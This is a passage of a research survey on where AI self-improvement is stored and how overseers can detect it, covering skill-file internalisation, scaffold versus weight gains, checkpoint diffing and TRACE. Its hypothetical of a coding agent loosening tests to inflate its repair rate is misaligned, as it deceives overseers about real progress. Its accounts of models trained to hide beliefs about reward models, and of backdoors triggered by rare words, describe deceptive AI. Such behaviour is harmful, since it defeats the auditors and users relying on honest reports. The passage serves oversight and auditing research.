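*Internalisation* goes the other way, from text into the weights. Developers have reason to want this, because the model has to process a skill file every time it uses it, and agents often don't open the file at all. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents successfully loaded a skill file and continued working in only 3.2% of 3.4 million recorded sessions.

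The standard technique is context distillation. It uses a teacher and a student, which can be two copies of the same model. In the version by Ye and colleagues, the text to internalise can be a set of notes that the model wrote about problems it had solved earlier. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The student gets a new problem and answers it without the notes.
2. The teacher gets the same problem, the notes and the student's answer. At every point in the answer, it calculates how likely each possible next word would be for a model that has read the notes.
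3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's.
4. The optimiser adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer together.

At each point in the answer, the difference between the two is:

D = Σᵥ S(v) log(S(v) / T(v))

S(v) is the student's probability for the word v, T(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the possible next words. D is zero when S and T are identical. The loss is the average of D over the whole answer.

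Suppose a test has just failed and the only possible next steps are to rerun the test alone or to start editing the code. The teacher has read the skill file about flaky tests and gives rerunning a probability of 80%. The student gives it 10%, so D is about 1.15. After training raises the student's probability to 70%, D falls to about 0.03 and the student behaves almost as if it had read the file.

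In an older version of the technique, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to imitate them. Letting the student write them means that it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. Ye and colleagues compared both versions with a model that simply had the notes in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or successful games:

| Task and model size | No notes | Notes in the prompt | Imitating the teacher's answers | Correcting the student's answers |
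|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 8 billion weights | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake (a navigation game), 1.7 billion | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 4 billion | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The trained models had no notes during these tests but still did slightly better than the models that could read them, possibly because training gave them practice on many similar problems. The choice between the two training methods matters less than the table suggests, because each game had only 128 test cases and the difference amounts to three or four of them. Side effects seem to have been small. On a separate test of following instructions, the models that learned from their own answers lost at most 0.6 points.

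### How the flaky-test lesson becomes unreadable

Suppose the coding agent's skill file describes the isolation procedure, including its 1,000 reruns, and contains a rule against loosening what a test checks. An overseer can read this page in a minute, question the number of reruns and correct a bad rule.

SkillCore trains skill files into a model's weights with a simpler method than context distillation. Liu, Ai and colleagues take records of sessions in which an agent opened a skill file and worked well. They delete the agent's request for the file, the file's text and any remarks about it, but keep what the agent did next. In an edited record, for example, an agent meets a failing test and runs only that test, without any stated reason. They then train a model on thousands of these records.

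The method does change behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the models' work on 348 tasks before and after training, scoring it from 1 to 5. The average rose by 1.00 for a model with 8 billion weights, but by only 0.22 for one with 72 billion. The scores cover the next few steps of a recorded session, not finished work. Claude had also selected and edited the training records, so it wasn't an independent judge.

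Some skill files contain private information that a model can't be expected to know, so it should keep opening them. Liu, Ai and colleagues therefore mixed in some unedited records. The smaller model's score rose more without these records, by 1.23, but it opened such files in only 13% of the cases that needed one, down from 50% before training. The 54% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the version without unedited records, not the recommended mixture.

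After training, the developer can delete the skill file about flaky tests, and the agent will still isolate suspicious tests. An overseer who searches the prompts and the scaffold will find nothing about this behavior. The overseer can watch the agent rerun a test but has to guess what rule the agent is following, including when it would stop rerunning the test.

Prohibitions, such as the ban on loosening tests, may be easier to lose than procedures because the record shows only the steps the agent took, not the ones it avoided. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens in SkillCore.

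Keeping the old file as documentation helps only for a while, because later training can change the model's behavior without changing the file. Zollo and Winter describe a similar problem in firms whose practice moves away from the written procedure.

Careless internalisation can also leave false traces. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of a training record with the sentence "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." If the developer removes the guidance but keeps the sentence, the model learns to cite text it can't see. An overseer who reads the agent's reasoning might look for a file that no longer exists. The paper's solution is to rewrite such sentences or exclude them from training.

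### When is it safe to delete the file?

Before deleting a skill file, a developer has to know that the model can do without it. The usual check is to compare the agent's scores with and without the file. *SKILL0* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to internalise skills, withdraws each file once the model no longer benefits from it.

*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows a flaw in using this check to clear out a library of skill files. If A is the score with the file and U is the score without it, the file's benefit is A − U. This is close to zero when the model has absorbed the skill, but also when the model fails both with and without the file. In the second case, deleting the file wrongly records the system as having the skill.

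They tested the check on 1,251 skill files with four models. For their main model, a rule that deletes a file when the benefit is smaller than 0.10 removed 57.5% of the files for skills that the model lacked with or without the file. Their own rule instead requires U to be at least 0.8 and some other model to do better on the task with the file, because otherwise the task may just be easy. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks on which the file helped no other model.

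Their rule removed none of the files for missing skills, but this follows from the definitions, since a skill counts as missing only if U is below 0.4. The fairer comparison uses one task to decide whether to delete a file and another to test whether the model has the skill. In that comparison, the common rule removed 45% of the files for missing skills and theirs removed 14%. That rate is much better, but still too high for files that contain safety rules. The verdicts also differed between models, so a developer has to repeat the check after switching models.

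### Another way to sort self-improvement

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improvement by its mechanism rather than by where the gains are stored, using names taken from human evolution. *Genetic* improvement changes the code and designs, including chip designs, that people or AI systems use to build AI. *Memetic* improvement works through data that saves effort later, such as tools, papers, proofs and an agent's notes. *Cooperative* improvement comes from specialisation within a group of agents, which frees resources the group can use to grow or specialise further.

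The division between genetic and memetic changes is better suited to forecasting than the four locations are. In this account, genetic changes affect how capable a design could become with ideal data and computing power, while memetic changes affect what a particular system can actually do. Forecasting how far self-improvement can go requires separating the two, and the four locations don't separate them.

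The memetic category is less helpful to an overseer because it covers both lessons written on a page that anyone can correct and lessons stored in a model's billions of weights. The skill file about flaky tests is memetic, and so is training the next model on sessions that used the file, because the category includes distilling one generation's data into the next.

The cooperative category exposes a weakness in sorting gains by location. A group of agents may improve because each has learned what to leave to the others. If the scaffold assigns the roles, the gain is in the scaffold, but if the agents settle into roles through their exchanges, the gain lies partly in the links among them, like the knowledge that Argote and Ingram found hard to move between firms. An overseer who inspects each agent separately could then miss it. Genewein and colleagues think that specialisation among today's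 agents is often superficial and comes from giving the same general model different prompts. Where that is so, much of the gain is still in text that an overseer can read.

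## How much of the improvement comes from each location?

Suppose a coding agent repairs 40% of flaky tests in January and 60% in June. In between, its developer installed a new checkpoint and the agent revised its skill file. The two scores show a gain of 20 points, but not which change produced it. To find out, the developer has to test the old and new versions of each part in every combination. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

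| | Old skill file | New skill file |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 40% | 45% |
| New checkpoint | 48% | 60% |

The new file adds 5 points if the developer keeps the old checkpoint, and the new checkpoint adds 8 points if the developer keeps the old file. That makes 13. The other 7 points appear only when the system has both:

60 − 48 − 45 + 40 = 7

Statisticians call this an interaction. The new file may help the new checkpoint more because that checkpoint is better at following instructions. Nobody can assign those 7 points to the weights alone or to the file alone, because they disappear if the developer removes either one.

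The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the system. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean its weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow around it, and whether they are right can depend on which they mean. The experimenter has to keep effort equal too, since an agent that makes twice as many attempts will often score higher without having stored anything new.

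The measured benefit of storage also depends on the choice of score. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that solved every new combination of familiar tasks on its first attempt. With its storage switched off, it eventually solved all of them, but only 6% on the first attempt. Counting only final successes would have shown no benefit from storage.

### Who writes the update, and who uses it

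Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, applied this approach to agents that improve with frozen weights. In each round, an agent attempted a batch of tasks, then an evolver read the records and edited the text the agent would use in the next batch. On two of the three benchmarks the evolver could edit only skill files, and on the third it could also edit instructions and memories. The tools and the program that ran the agent never changed. The gains they measured were therefore stored in prompts, although they use the word "harness".

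They write the gain for one pairing of agent and evolver as:

Δ(f, e) = J(f, H) − J(f, H₀)

J is the share of tasks solved, f is the model doing the tasks and e is the evolver. H₀ is the starting text and H is the text with that evolver's updates. From this they define two measures:

- The *updating* gain of an evolver is the average Δ across three fixed agents.
- The *benefit* of a model is the largest Δ it reaches with any of three fixed evolvers.

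Seven models served as evolvers, from Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, to Claude Opus 4.6. The best and worst evolvers were never more than 3.1 points apart on any benchmark, and their order changed from one benchmark to another. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, but last on MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, with 0.6. On SkillsBench, a collection of tasks from many fields, Qwen3.5-9B came first with 3.8 points, ahead of Opus with 2.3.

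On one SkillsBench task, an agent running on Opus scored 0.67 because it didn't filter out certain events. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill file for the task, and the agent scored 1.0 with either one. Both files prescribed the same steps in the same order. The smaller model may have matched Opus because it is easier to see from a record what went wrong than to do the task.

A spread of 3.1 points is small compared with the differences between agents, but not compared with the gains themselves. On SkillsBench, the best evolver's gain was two and a half times that of Qwen3-235B. Averaging across agents also hides how much they differ. Two of the three fixed agents, Opus and Sonnet 4.6, gained less than 3 points each on SWE-bench Verified even with the best of the three evolvers used to measure benefit, so at least three-quarters of Qwen3-235B's 8.2-point average must have come from the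 third agent. In the SkillOpt experiments, smaller models gained less when they edited their own files, which also suggests that the evolver can matter.

The models differed much more in how far they benefited. The table, based on the results of Lin and colleagues, gives the points that each model gained with its best evolver, followed by the percentage of tasks it solved before any updates:

| Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
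|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6) | +1.0 (from 3.6) | +5.8 (from 0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7) | +4.3 (from 25.0) | +1.1 (from 4.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2) | +7.0 (from 28.0) | +7.0 (from 0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0) | +3.6 (from 42.4) | +15.1 (from 5.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2) | +3.2 (from 54.0) | +3.5 (from 24.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2) | +3.6 (from 61.0) | +5.8 (from 25.6) |

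On SWE-bench Verified, mid-level models benefited most. Lin and colleagues attribute the strong models' small gains to a ceiling effect, since these models already solve most of the tasks. That is probably only part of the reason, because Opus also gained a smaller share of the points still available to it: a tenth of roughly 26, compared with about a quarter of 79 for Qwen3-235B. The tasks Opus still fails may be ones where written advice doesn't help.

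The weak models had the most room to improve, so their small gains need a different explanation. Lin and colleagues found in the SkillsBench records that weak models often failed to open a skill file at all. Qwen3-32B opened one in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run, Qwen3-32B picked the right file but put the request inside a larger command, which the software did not accept.

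Weak models also often failed to follow the files they opened. Another language model judged that when the models opened a file, Opus followed it in 76% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 14%. Qwen3-32B's adherence, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after it opened the file to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

Lin and colleagues found these failures on SkillsBench, but the weakest model gained least only on MCP-Atlas. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus, while Qwen3-235B gained least, although it opened files as reliably as Opus did. The SkillsBench results are also noisy. The pass rates are consistent with a set of 86 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points would be five tasks.

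The agents are also hard to compare because the evolver works from each agent's own records, so each agent ends up with different text. A weak agent may gain little because it can't use good advice, or because its confused attempts gave the evolver little to learn from. Giving every agent the same finished file would distinguish these explanations. The scores also include early tasks, which the agents attempted before most of the updates existed, so they probably understate how much the finished text helps.

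Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend money on a better agent before a better evolver, and their final scores support this well. On MCP-Atlas, changing the evolver moved any agent's score by at most 5.1 points, whereas Opus and Qwen3-235B started 36 points apart. A gain stored in text also depends heavily on the weights of the model that uses it, and this result is more useful for the question of location. A developer who installs a new checkpoint may change the value of every skill file without editing any of them.

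### SIA: scaffold first, then weights

Lin and colleagues never trained a model, but the system in *SIA* changes both its weights and its scaffold. The task agent uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the task agent's logs and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold (which here includes the instructions) or train an adapter for the model. On all three tasks in the paper, it rewrote the scaffold first and switched to training when progress stalled.

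The first task is to choose the right criminal charge for a Chinese court case out of 191 possibilities. The second is to write a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures, where the score is 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds. The third is to clean up noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better on all three:

| Task | First agent | Earlier best result | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weights |
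|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Fast program | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The scaffold's share of the total gain ranges from 1% for the fast program to 64% for the criminal charges and 80% for gene activity. Any overall figure for that share would therefore depend mostly on the choice of tasks to average.

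Even for a single task, these shares don't cleanly separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of training, because the experiment never trained the weights with the first scaffold, one of the four combinations in the flaky-test example. Training alone might have reached 70% on the criminal charges, or it might have failed completely. Because the scaffold was always improved first, its share also includes any improvement that either method could have made.

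To train the model, the system also generates and scores many new attempts, and some of the improvement may come from having more attempts to choose from. A fair comparison would give the scaffold-only version, with its weights frozen, the same number of attempts.

The final score of 70.1% comes from test cases that had already shaped the weights, because the system ran the model's programs on those cases during training and used the results as rewards. Performance on new cases could be lower.

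The gap between the two versions also seems unstable. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports that adding weight updates cut the fast program's running time by 19%, whereas the full paper's figures amount to a 92% cut. The abstract doesn't give the running times, so the difference could lie in either version. In the full paper, the program from scaffold changes alone was more than ten times slower than the earlier best result, which makes it a weak baseline. The paper also mentions experiments on a wider set of tasks without reporting their results, and three tasks are too few to show how often training helps.

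The gene-activity result in *SIA* suggests that a scaffold edit could supply a gain found through training, although *SIA* argues that weight updates add knowledge no scaffold edit could. After training, the model wrote two extra lines of code that replace negative values with zero and round the rest to whole numbers, since a cell can't contain half a molecule. These lines produced the improvement from 0.241 to 0.289. The scaffold loop didn't produce them, but anyone can now paste them into the scaffold and use them with the original weights, so the gain doesn't have to stay in the trained weights. The fast program also keeps its speed without the model that wrote it.

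### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

If weights and scaffold both contribute, how far could a system get by changing only the scaffold? Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues approach this with a short mathematical argument. Suppose an agent keeps revising a piece of work whose quality V lies between 0 and 1, and let η be the gain in each round. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

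η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

For example, if the work starts at 0.6, at most 40 rounds can add 0.01 or more.

The same reasoning applies to any lower ceiling. An agent that can't run tests may be unable to get past 0.7 however often it revises, because it can't see its remaining mistakes. Its gains shrink as it approaches 0.7. If it then builds a tool for running tests, the ceiling might rise to 0.85 and the gains could pick up again, even though the weights haven't changed. Eventually the agent may reach a limit that no scaffold the model can build will overcome, and that it can pass only if someone changes the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this limit V*(W), where W is the frozen weights.

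The mathematics is sound, and the authors checked the algebra by computer. The proof covers only what follows *if* two assumptions hold:

- **The scaffold can extend the agent's reach.** Rewriting the scaffold makes results possible that the agent could not have produced before with the same weights.
- **The weights set a final limit.** No scaffold that the model can construct will push quality above V*(W).

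The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support for the first assumption. However, some of its later agents made several attempts at each problem, so part of its gain could come from extra search among results that were already within reach.

The second assumption is harder to state precisely. Since quality can't exceed 1, every system has some ceiling, and the assumption is informative only if weaker weights mean a lower one. It also depends on what counts as scaffold. A frozen model could write a program that trains a second model and then call that model as a tool. V*(W) could be very high if the second model is part of the scaffold, but if it counts as new weights, the system is no longer frozen. *SIA* gives a small example on the criminal charges task, where the scaffold-only agent built a conventional text classifier, which learns from labelled cases, while gpt-oss-120b stayed the same.

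The argument also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or how long it would take to reach. Frozen weights are therefore weak evidence that a system has stopped improving, which matters for safety rules that call for new tests mainly after training.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help. If several agents work in parallel and a program picks the best answer, the system can do no better than the best agent. A majority vote could do better, but only if fewer than half the agents fail on any one task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents from one model family, and a majority failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

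The observations fit a ceiling but don't confirm it. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, each saved version tended to change about 0.77 times as much code as the one before. Human programmers showed a similar decline, with a ratio of 0.86, in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. People usually make big changes first and small corrections later, so this pattern would appear whether or not the agents were near a ceiling.

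The experiment they propose, but did not run, would keep one model and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the existing code.
4. It can also write its own tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after succeeding. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. The share is meant to show whether a better scaffold lets the agent solve more tasks or only solve the same ones sooner. If the agent only solves the same tasks sooner, the share should level off at the same value for every scaffold, and the first assumption would fail for these scaffolds. If the agent can solve more tasks, the share should level off at a higher value. Only with the fourth scaffold should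 the share be able to rise again during a run.

### Taking the lesson away again

Comparing scaffolds shows how much a part contributes, but an overseer may want to know how much a single lesson contributes. The direct way to find out is to remove the lesson, keep everything else the same and repeat the test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robots, makes this kind of control central to its definition of recursive self-improvement.

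They apply it to the improver, the part of a system that revises how the system learns. SkillOpt's evolver, for example, keeps notes on which kinds of edit have helped. Do those notes make it a better evolver? An experimenter could show it new failures twice, once with the notes and once without, and then compare the agents that result:

J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

F stands for the new failures. I₁ is the improver with its acquired knowledge, I₀ is the same improver without it, and J measures how well a learner performs after following the procedure the improver produced. If the inequality holds, the knowledge has improved the improver.

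A system that meets this condition still might not be fully recursive, because Luo and colleagues also require the improver to help produce its own next improvement. To test this, the experimenter has I₁ revise itself twice from the same starting point, once with its knowledge available and once without. The successor produced with the knowledge has to outperform both the one produced without it and I₁ itself. None of the robot studies they reviewed had isolated such a gain.

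The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent made every edit is a related control. It shows the value of changing the editor, but not which of the editor's lessons caused the improvement.

An experimenter can easily withhold a lesson stored in a file by copying the system and restoring an earlier version of the notes, leaving everything else unchanged. When Bai and colleagues withheld the test results from agents revising robot programs, the agents' average advantage over starting again fell only from 10.2 to 8.7 table arrangements out of 45.

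When the gains are stored in text, an experimenter can measure the contribution of single sentences. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examines skill files that got worse after a model rewrote them 30 times without any feedback. The researchers restored lost passages in groups and tested each version. Restoring the knowledge that the model would not have supplied by itself recovered much of the lost performance. Most of the value of an expert's file apparently comes from the parts the model doesn't already know.

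A lesson stored in the weights is much harder to withhold. The experimenter can load an older checkpoint, but that also removes everything else the model has learned since. An older checkpoint therefore doesn't work for the test of recursion, which requires the same improver with and without its knowledge, because the older checkpoint is a different improver. Luo and colleagues write that this case needs "a design of its own". The experimenter could train a second model from the same starting point on the same material minus the lesson, but this requires another training run, and the two models may also differ for unrelated reasons.

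Developers can more easily measure each location's contribution if they keep learned weights in separate modules. *SPIRE* (2026) describes a robot system that stores a controller for each skill. After learning skills A and B, the system learned a third skill faster. The researchers then reset the stored controllers to see which had helped. For one type of control, resetting both lowered early performance on the third skill by 0.240. Resetting only A lowered it by 0.112, and resetting only B lowered it by 0.180. These separate losses add up to 0.292, more than the combined loss, probably because part of the benefit required both skills and was therefore counted twice. As with the invented flaky-test scores, that part can't be credited to either skill alone.

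The opposite error can occur when the same information is stored in more than one place. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes a robot that has to put a pair of scissors in a drawer. The robot reaches for the scissors straight away, until someone tells it to open the drawer first. To measure how much this correction helps, an experimenter would delete it, reset the scene and allow the same number of attempts. But if another record contains the same information, the robot may still open the drawer first, and the correction will look useless. Deleting a skill file could also have little effect if the developer has already trained its lesson into the model.

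### Better algorithms or more computing power?

For whole generations of models, researchers usually divide progress between better methods and more computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. But that figure excludes the computing power used for research, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need to run thousands of experiments to find a method that needs less computing power in the final training run.

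Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to mean improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. These improvements are first stored as external artifacts, namely training code, datasets and written methods. When a developer uses them to train a model, the resulting capability is also stored in the model's weights. A developer who deletes those weights still has the artifacts needed to train another model.

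Kaplan's published figures also help show which stage of training produced a gain. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, lists three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Since pre-training was roughly constant, most of these gains probably came from later training, such as reinforcement learning, which also stores them in the weights. However, part of o1's lead comes from reasoning at length before it answers each question.

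OpenAI's chief scientist gives more of the credit to pre-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But a curve of loss over time doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

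The gain from a method can also depend on computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. The credit the design gets therefore depends on the size of the run used to measure it.

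These comparisons also combine methods that people devised with methods that AI systems helped find, and only the second kind could count as self-improvement. To estimate how much of the improvement comes from the second kind, a company could give research teams the same projects and computing budget, give some teams full access to its models and others none, and compare the training methods they produce.

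## Can an overseer find and understand a gain?

An overseer can't tell from a rise in a system's score what the system has learned. Suppose the coding agent's repair rate for flaky tests rises from 40% to 60%, partly because it has learned to loosen tests it can't repair. To catch this, an overseer has to notice that the agent changed, understand the new rule, and predict its effects in other projects. Storing a gain as readable text makes it easier to notice and understand, but helps much less with predicting its effects.

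### Noticing that something changed

Programmers track changes to their files with version-control programs, which save each version with its date, its author and usually a short reason for the change. These programs can also compare any two versions and list the added and deleted lines in a "diff". If the agent adds "If the test still fails, relax its final check" to its skill file, the diff shows only that line. The same method works for scaffold code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also records which agent each new agent came from.

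A version history covers only the files someone has put in it. An agent that saves memories to a database can change its behaviour many times a day without producing a diff, unless the developer adds those memories to the version history too.

A change to a model's weights is also easy to detect. A short program can reduce a checkpoint to a fingerprint of a few dozen characters, and changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint. But a different fingerprint shows only that the checkpoint is new. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't compute the fingerprint and has to trust the developer to announce changes.

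External artifacts are the easiest to miss because they may belong to someone else. If the lesson about flaky tests is in a public test library, that library's version history records it, but an overseer will look there only after finding out that the agent uses the library.

### An agent that keeps its knowledge in files

In September 2026, Meta described an agent designed so that experts can read what it has learned. The agent helps specialists assess products in one area of compliance. Its developers keep the specialists' knowledge in more than 200 text files and do not change the model's weights. Some files state the company's position on a question, while others define terms or specify when a position applies. Separate procedures, called recipes, contain the steps of an analysis but no facts about the subject. Each file also lists the files it depends on and those that depend on it.

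When an expert corrects the agent, the system turns the correction into an edit in four stages:

- **Diagnosis.** The system checks whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from its files. If so, the fault is in a recipe. If not, the files lack some knowledge. If the experts disagree among themselves, people have to settle the question.
- **Editing.** Several agents work out the smallest change that would fix the problem. Another agent, which sees the diff but not the reasons for it, looks for contradictions. A conventional program checks for faults such as references to missing files.
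- **Testing.** The agent repeats the original task, and a judge that doesn't know what changed compares the result with the expert's correction. The agent also answers a set of older test questions again, in case the edit has damaged something else.
- **Approval.** An expert reads the diff and the test results and decides whether to accept the edit. The original case then joins the test set.

This helps an overseer with all three tasks. The version history shows that a file changed, the diff shows how it changed, and the dependency lists and repeated tests give some warning of side effects.

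Meta reports no regressions over six weeks of development, but this can only mean that the tests didn't find any. It also says that an expert can review an edit in 30 seconds. Both are the company's own results, and it doesn't give the number of edits or test questions. The method also depends on experts who can recognise a wrong answer, and they are harder to find when an agent learns something that no expert knows.

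### Readable text can still surprise its readers

One person would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 edits at 30 seconds each. Meta says that people can't maintain so many interdependent files by hand, so agents do most of the checking before an expert sees the diff. The company argues that the reviewing agent can't inherit the blind spots of the agents that wrote the edit, because it shares no context with them. But if they all run on the same model, they would share any blind spots that came from its training.

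Edits that are harmless on their own can also do damage together. Suppose one skill file has the coding agent rerun a failing test up to 1,000 times, and another has it mark a test as repaired once the test passes. Together, these rules let the agent mark a test as repaired after one success in 1,000 runs. A reviewer who sees one diff at a time could easily approve both. Checking every pair among 200 files would take 19,900 comparisons. Meta's dependency lists narrow the search, but they include only the connections that someone has declared.

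A file also describes what the model should do, which may differ from what it does. Lin and colleagues found that weak models often ignore the skill files they open. A file's version history doesn't show when this happens.

People can usually read only a sample of a dataset, and its effects appear only after someone trains a model on it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, mixed flawed medical answers into otherwise clean training data and measured how often four models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. When flawed answers made up just 1% of the data, this rate rose by about 30 percentage points for one model and 24 for another. They compared each trained model with the original, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning in general.

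An overseer could easily miss such a small share. If a fraction q of a dataset is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen examples include at least one bad one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 100, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is 63%, so a reader will see none more than a third of the time. The reader also has to recognise a bad example. In related experiments in the same report, answers with subtle errors often made models about as dishonest as answers with severe errors did.

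### Comparing two checkpoints

When a gain is stored in the weights, researchers using model diffing have to find interpretable patterns among billions of small differences. They can compare the weights themselves, the network's internal signals (activations), or the model's outputs.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Training may raise the score of a word that the model still almost never produces. Someone reading the model's answers would miss that change, but Diff Mining can find it in four steps:

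1. Run both checkpoints on the same ordinary web text. Kocher and colleagues suggest the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 points of comparison.
2. At each point, calculate the change in every token's score.
3. Pick the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these groups of 100, and list the most frequent ones.

In symbols, the change in the score of token v after a piece of text x is:

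Δ(v, x) = new score(v, x) − old score(v, x)

The result is a ranked list of words. If the developer trained the model on documents about baking cakes, "cake" may be near the top even though the web text is unrelated to baking. The method needs the raw scores but not the weights, and both checkpoints must divide text into the same tokens.

In one experiment, Kocher and colleagues diluted the special training material with up to twice as much ordinary text, which makes the change harder to detect. At every mixture, Diff Mining found more relevant words than an earlier method based on activations. A GPT-5 agent investigating the models also described their training more accurately when it had the list from Diff Mining.

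A harder test used a 70-billion-weight model. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief. In all, it included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. In an earlier contest to uncover these beliefs, some teams had failed after tens of hours of work.

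This would give an auditor a useful start, but "a third" is a generous count because Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs and looked for words that matched them. They matched "math" to the belief that answers should reassure the user that maths can be difficult, which an auditor who saw only the word would be unlikely to guess. The choice of web text also affects which words appear. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which were related to a belief about answers in Spanish.

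For the flaky-test lesson, the list might include "rerun" or "isolate". The overseer would learn that training had affected how the agent handles tests, but not whether the agent repairs them or loosens them.

### Looking for harmful training in the weights

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that uses only weights, so an auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model. TRACE addresses the narrower question of how far training taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

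The auditor first trains reference copies of the original model. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and others learn ordinary useful tasks. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives its update. The auditor then calculates an average harmful update, H, and an average harmless update, N, which gives refusals and useful tasks equal influence. TRACE looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest to the unknown update, ΔW:

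ΔW ≈ aH + bN

score = a / (a + b)

The amounts a and b can't be negative. A score near 1 means the update mostly resembles harmful training, and a score near 0 means it mostly resembles harmless training.

Bao and colleagues tested this on 760 checkpoints, 190 from each of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Harmful examples made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training material. The scores put each model's checkpoints in almost exactly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

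TRACE's score might have detected only that a model had seen harmful requests. To check, the researchers trained pairs of checkpoints on the same requests, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE scored a randomly chosen complying checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen refusing one about 99% of the time.

TRACE did much worse on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Here the trigger was a rare word that made the model reply with toxic text. TRACE scored a backdoored checkpoint higher than a harmless one only 23% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. This rose to 72% after Bao and colleagues added reference copies with the same kind of backdoor. TRACE works best when the auditor already knows what kind of harm to look for and can produce examples of it.

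The method is also unproven for the many self-improving systems, including Cursor's Composer, that use reinforcement learning. Bao and colleagues tested it only on models that learned from example answers.

### Each kind of comparison misses something

*Diff Mining* and TRACE used different models and different measures of success, so their results don't show which approach is better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight model. The best single method extracted the main directions of change from the weights and translated them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, one of its first ten words named the hidden behaviour.

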